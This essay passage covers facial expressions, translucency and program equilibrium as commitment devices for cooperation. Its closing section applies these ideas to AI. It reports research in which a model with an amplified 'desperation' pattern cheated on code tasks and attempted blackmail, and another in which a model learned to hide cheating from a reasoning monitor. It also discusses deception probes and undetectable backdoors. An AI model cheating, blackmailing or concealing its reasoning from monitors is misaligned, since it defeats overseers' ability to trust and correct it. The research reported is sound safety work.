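Some facial expressions may carry more information than people use. Reed and DeScioli describe an experiment in which Reed and colleagues filmed people talking before they played a prisoner's dilemma, then coded their facial movements. The coding distinguished felt smiles, which involve the muscle around the eyes, from more contrived ones. Players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, but the people they smiled at were not reliably more likely to do so.

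Reed and DeScioli suggest that the partners may have either distrusted the smiles or believed them and seen a chance to take advantage. The second explanation fits the prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish player earns more by defecting against a known cooperator. Sparks and colleagues count the same experiment as evidence that players could predict each other's choices, so some players may well have recognised a cooperator and defected anyway. In other experiments, however, people who received more smiles cooperated more.

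Felt and contrived smiles both predicted cooperation, which is a problem for Frank's account. If a smile is trustworthy because nobody can produce it at will, only felt smiles should predict cooperation. Perhaps people who mean to cooperate also try harder to seem friendly. In that case, the smile is informative only because most defectors don't bother to smile, and a defector who made the effort could copy it.

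The main evidence on threats comes from *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (Reed, DeScioli and Pinker, 2014), which reports an experiment using an online ultimatum game with a dollar at stake. Before making an offer, the proposer saw a written demand from the responder and a short video of the responder's face, either angry or neutral. Some responders demanded half the money, which was believable without any show of anger because people often reject offers of less than half. Others demanded 70 per cent, which was harder to believe because carrying out the threat would mean turning down an even split and getting nothing.

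The angry face raised offers when the responder demanded 70 per cent, but made no difference when the responder demanded half. If anger had simply frightened people or made them want to please the responder, it should have raised offers in both cases. The result supports the idea that an angry face makes a doubtful threat more credible.

Reed, DeScioli and Pinker's experiment does not support the idea that an angry face is hard to fake. The responder was an actress trained to look angry, and the researchers wrote her messages. They concluded that angry expressions are honest signals, but the actress in the video was not going to reject any offer. The experiment shows that people respond to angry expressions, including those a trained person produces on request.

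Daniel Chen and colleagues found in *The Strategic Display of Emotions* (2019) that ordinary people can do something similar. In their experiments, a manager looked at pictures of two workers and chose one to do a task, which was sometimes worth having and sometimes not. The workers changed their expressions depending on whether they wanted to be chosen. This worked, though they could have gained more by doing it more thoroughly.

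The signs of honesty are much easier to fake in a picture than in a conversation. *Predictable and predictive emotions* (Schniter and Sheremeta, 2014) cites research suggesting that emotional displays are mostly involuntary and that high expressiveness is hard to imitate. Frank's theory could still hold despite some faking if keeping up an act through a long conversation were so hard that most cheats gave themselves away.

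Manson and colleagues' study of small talk gives one reason to doubt Frank's theory. The students completed a questionnaire on mild psychopathic traits, such as a lack of feeling for others and a readiness to manipulate them. Students with higher scores were less likely to cooperate with partners who had often interrupted them. Yet after ten minutes of conversation, partners expected slightly more cooperation from high scorers than from others, after controlling for the partners' own choices. The effect was weak and disappeared when the analysis included the four gestures. But it is the opposite of what Frank's theory predicts, and it fits the common description of psychopaths as charming.

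## Agents whose dispositions can be read, human and artificial

Experiments suggest that people read strangers' intentions a little better than chance. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier had already worked out how much better than chance they need to be for it to be rational to keep agreements. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tried to show that rational people keep agreements even when they could gain by breaking them. The book is not about emotions, but its argument, like Frank's, depends on dispositions that other people can see.

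### How much people need to see

Gauthier compares two kinds of people. Cheats do whatever benefits them most at the moment of choice. Conditional cooperators cooperate with people they expect to cooperate, and otherwise defect. If everyone is transparent, so that others can read their dispositions with certainty, conditional cooperators benefit from each other and cheats find no one to exploit. Since nobody is that easy to read, Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning others read their dispositions better than chance but make errors.

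In his one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. Let *p* be the chance that two conditional cooperators recognise each other, *q* the chance that a cheat manages to exploit a conditional cooperator, and *r* the share of conditional cooperators in the population. The average payoffs are:

- conditional cooperators: 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3
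- cheats: 1/3 + 2*rq*/3

Conditional cooperators do better when

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*.

*Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) gives the condition for any payoffs. With the payoffs used here, *p* must be more than 3 times *q* when half the population cooperates conditionally, and more than 11 times *q* when only a tenth does. Even when almost everyone does, *p* must be more than twice *q*, because a cheat gains twice as much from a victim as a conditional cooperator gains from recognising another.

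People in the laboratory seem to fall well short of this. At the accuracy found in the six experiments on predicting cooperation, about 59 per cent of honest people and 41 per cent of cheats would look trustworthy in an evenly split population. If partners judge each other independently, two honest people will trust each other only 35 per cent of the time, so *p* is 0.35 while *q* is 0.41. The ratio of *p* to *q* is then below 1, and it needs to be above 3. If the two groups' signals were two standard deviations apart, as in the worked example of Frank's model, the ratio would be about 4.4. The comparison is a little unfair to Frank, because Gauthier's people have to play whoever they meet, while Frank's can look for a more promising partner. But it suggests that Frank's honest people depend heavily on being able to choose their partners.

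The argument has a gap even when everyone is transparent. Suppose two people each cooperate only if they expect the other to. Mintoff points out in *Gauthier on Rational Cooperation* that each can see the other's disposition perfectly and still have no reason to expect cooperation, because each one's choice depends on what the other will do. Mintoff's simplest repair is to make cooperation depend on the other person's disposition instead, so that a conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone they believe to be a conditional cooperator.

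Gauthier also treats everyone else's dispositions as fixed while one person chooses their own. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument may therefore apply only to a single rational person joining a population of simple rule-followers. This is a serious problem for Gauthier, who was trying to say what rational people would choose, but it matters less for Frank, whose people inherit their dispositions rather than choose them.

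### Is it still a prisoner's dilemma?

Binmore thinks both men commit what game theorists call the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses only between cooperating and defecting. If players can first adopt a disposition that others see and respond to, they are choosing between dispositions, which is a different game with different payoffs. Cooperation may well be the best choice in that game, but anyone in an actual prisoner's dilemma should still defect.

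Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, denies that Gauthier's position is incoherent. He takes the payoffs in a game to represent what each player would prefer if the decision involved nobody else, so they do not by definition determine what a rational player will do. One can therefore argue coherently, whether or not the argument succeeds, that rational players cooperate. Parfit (2001) describes Gauthier as revising the usual theory of self-interest to say that people should aim to benefit themselves through their dispositions rather than their acts. Someone who accepts the usual theory can agree that an honest disposition is worth having and still think that keeping a particular promise is irrational.

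Frank does not need to win this argument, because he claims that honest people can end up richer than cheats and accepts that some of honest people's acts are irrational. Binmore's larger game is also the one that matters for evolution, since natural selection favours or eliminates dispositions according to all their consequences, including how other people react. The fallacy would undermine Frank's claim only if he had not explained why people react as they do, and most of his book is about that. Binmore also objects, on more empirical grounds, that any newspaper reports plenty of successful deceit. This is evidence against transparency, but Frank's model also includes successful cheats.

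Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, fully accept Binmore's criticism and try to save what they can of Frank's theory. They argue that emotions can work as commitment devices in assurance games, though not in prisoner's dilemmas. The usual example is the stag hunt. In the version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag. Anyone who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and anyone who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. A hunter should therefore hunt the stag if the other seems more than 75 per cent likely to do the same. A show of enthusiasm that raises that estimate from 60 to 80 per cent benefits both of them.

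False beards are much less of a problem here. A hare hunter who pretends to be keen on stag still gets 3, so there is no profit in the pretence. (That changes if two hare hunters get in each other's way, because then each would like to send the other after the stag.)

Frank's position and Ross and Dumouchel's revision of it are closer than they look. In Frank's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a cooperator gets 6 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. If guilt makes defecting against a cooperator feel like a loss of 3, the choice is between 3 and 4, and the player prefers to cooperate. Against a defector, the player still prefers to defect and get 2 instead of nothing. In their own preferences, two people who both feel this guilt are playing an assurance game, and they only need to recognise each other. But someone without guilt still gets the full 6, and so gains by seeming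 prone to guilt. Ross and Dumouchel's revision describes how honest people coordinate, but it leaves out the cheats, who were the reason Frank needed signals that are hard to fake.

Ross and Dumouchel also disagree with Frank about what emotions are. He treats them as inner states that show involuntarily on the face. They think emotions are social signals whose meaning depends on shared conventions, and that people use them to settle what game they are playing. Frank replied in the same issue of the journal with *In Defense of Sincerity Detection* (2004) and, as its title indicates, still held that people can detect sincerity. Ross and Dumouchel closed the exchange with *Sincerity is Just Consistency* (2004). The disagreement matters in practice because a better instrument might read emotions more accurately than a face allows if they are inner states, but not if they are conventional signals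 with no inner state behind them.

### Changing one's mind in public

Visibility can also enter the game without anyone choosing a disposition. Capraro and Halpern (2016) consider a player who intends to cooperate but is tempted to switch. Standard game theory assumes that switching has no effect on what the other player does. A translucent player thinks the other might notice, perhaps by sensing guilt, and respond. *Translucent Players* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, formalizes this by letting a player's beliefs about the others depend on whether the player sticks to the original plan or abandons it.

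Suppose I am sure that you will cooperate unless you notice me changing my mind, in which case you will defect. With Frank's payoffs, cooperating gets me 4 and defecting gets me 6 − 4α on average, where α is the probability that you notice. I should therefore cooperate if α is at least 0.5. If I think there is only an 80 per cent chance that you were going to cooperate in the first place, α has to be at least 0.625.

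People's ability to sense each other's guilt might explain much of the cooperation between people who are face to face. In an anonymous experiment conducted over computers, though, nobody can sense anyone's guilt, so a player who cooperates because others might sense it is making a mistake, perhaps out of habit. The model shows what follows if players believe that others can see a change of mind, whether or not that belief is true.

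### Programs that read each other

Computer programs make explicit the larger game that Binmore describes. Each player submits a program, each program receives the other's code as input, and the programs make the moves. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this makes cooperation possible in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

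With Frank's payoffs, two players who submit this program get 4 each. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets 2 at most. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the pair is an equilibrium. Cooperation can be an equilibrium here because the players choose programs instead of moves, and a program can't be changed after the other side has committed itself.

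That last point answers a question the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises about transparent people: why should anyone expect them to carry out a visible intention if they would benefit from ignoring it? Although a person can drop an intention after forming it, a program's code determines what it does.

The program in Tennenholtz's paper, which is not about emotions, resembles a green beard that is unusually hard to fake. Its text is both the mark that other programs check for and the instructions that produce the cooperation, so nobody can copy the mark without also copying the behaviour. Stickiness is similarly both mark and behaviour in the social amoeba.

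But the program recognises only exact copies of itself, so adding a space to one of them makes both defect. A more useful program would work out what the other will do, but two programs that each simulate the other can go on forever, which is a worse form of Mintoff's problem. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) offers a solution. His program cooperates with some small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. It always ends with cooperation, which each earlier step then copies, so both programs cooperate. The two programs need not be identical, and a program that always defects gets almost nothing extra from the encounter.

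Programs that read each other may exploit unconditional kindness, so visible honesty needs to come with a visible willingness to withdraw it. The philosopher Peter Danielson designed a program that cooperates only if its cooperation makes a difference to the other program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it cooperates with copies of itself but defects against programs that cooperate unconditionally. It therefore does better than a version of Gauthier's conditional cooperator, which cooperates with unconditional cooperators.

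Language models can now write such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had models submit programs that could inspect each other's code. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, but others were purely payoff-maximizing or deceptive, so agents that can make credible promises evidently don't always make them.

### From faces to AI systems

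Research on cooperation between AI systems generally starts from code, contracts and institutions. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Allan Dafoe and colleagues treat commitment as one of four things that cooperative agents need, along with understanding, communication and institutions. Applying Frank's conditions to AI systems is mostly an inference from shared structure, since an AI system could also benefit from a disposition that others can see and that is hard to fake.

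A chatbot's emotional language is poor evidence of such a disposition. A chatbot that sounds sorry has learned to produce apologetic text, and the apology may have no connection with what it does next. Expressions chosen by a designer can still make people more cooperative. In *The Influence of Emotions in Embodied Agents on Human Decision-Making* (2010), Celso de Melo, Peter Carnevale and Jonathan Gratch had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against two animated characters. Both characters followed Tit for Tat and differed only in the facial expressions their designers had given them. People cooperated more with the character whose expressions suggested that it valued cooperation.

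But an AI's emotional display could also have an inner cause. In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic identified patterns of activity inside one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that correspond to emotions such as desperation and calm. When they artificially strengthened the desperation pattern, the model became more likely to cheat on programming tasks and to attempt blackmail in a test scenario. The commitment theory requires a state that affects behaviour and that others can detect, and the desperation pattern looks like such a state, whether or not the model feels anything.

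The analogy with blushing is imperfect because the desperation pattern sometimes made the model cheat more while its text remained perfectly composed. Koliofotis relies on one mechanism causing both the sign and the act, but here the internal pattern was linked to the behaviour and only loosely to the words. The pattern is therefore a better guide than the text to what the model will do.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a simple statistical detector to spot deception from a language model's internal activity. Given one honest and one deceptive response, the detector rated the deceptive one as more suspicious at least 96 per cent of the time on every test set. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the averages for honest and deceptive responses would be about two and a half standard deviations apart,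 compared with two in the worked example of Frank's model and half or less when people judge each other. The researchers still considered the detector too weak to be a robust defence, and nobody had trained the model to evade it.

Training can produce false signals of honesty, because developers who reward a model for looking honest favour any change that makes it look more honest, whether or not it becomes more honest. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, and it learned to cheat without writing about it.

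The best response is to leave the signal out of training and use it only for checking. This would keep the signal closer to those in Frank's account, where the outward signs of guilt began as by-products, not yet shaped for show. But I doubt the separation can be complete. A developer who scraps every model that fails the check and trains another is still selecting for models that pass. This selection is much weaker than training directly on the signal, but over enough attempts it works in the same direction.

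Reading the code of a short program like Tennenholtz's is enough to know what it will do. A large language model has billions of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and nobody can yet work out its behaviour by reading them. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a behaviour in it that no efficient test of its responses will reveal. For some simple kinds of model, even someone who has the weights cannot find the hidden behaviour.

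This is less damaging than it sounds, for two reasons. Gauthier's condition requires a high enough ratio of correct recognitions to harmful mistakes, so an inspector who is usually right may be enough, at least where most systems are honest. And the whole system doesn't have to be readable if a readable part controls the important action. For example, two companies' models could negotiate a deal while a short program holds both payments and releases them only when each side has delivered. Because the program supplies the commitment, the models' characters matter much less. This works only for promises simple enough to write into a program.

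Someone who inspects a system also needs to know that it is the one they will be dealing with. An employer who interviews Frank's blusher gets the same person on the job, but a company can show an inspector one model and run another, or run the same model with different instructions. Cryptographic fingerprints can show that two sets of weights are identical, and secure hardware can certify which software is running. The certificate also has to cover the instructions and any surrounding software, and it does not cover later updates. These engineering problems are probably easier than predicting behaviour from weights, but an honest-looking model is not much of a commitment device until someone solves them.

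If AI systems could show each other exactly what they would do, their threats would become as credible as their promises. The extortionist in the earlier example had to be visibly furious, and one victim in ten misread him. A program that destroys property whenever its demand goes unmet would not need to show anger, and its victims would not misread it. Two programs could also commit to incompatible demands. If each insists on $7 of a $10 sum and rejects anything less, both get nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo's forum post *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019) describes how agents could be pushed to commit before they have thought carefully, because whoever commits first leaves the other to adapt.

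Potential victims can make commitments too. The extortionist in that example gains $3 from each person who pays and loses $1 on each who refuses, so threatening people indiscriminately is profitable only if more than a quarter of them give in. If he can see who will refuse, he has no reason to threaten them. A visible policy of never paying therefore protects whoever has it, provided the extortionist sees it before he commits to carrying out his threat. If he has already committed, refusing costs the victim $10 of property where paying would have cost $3, and transparency leaves both of them worse off.
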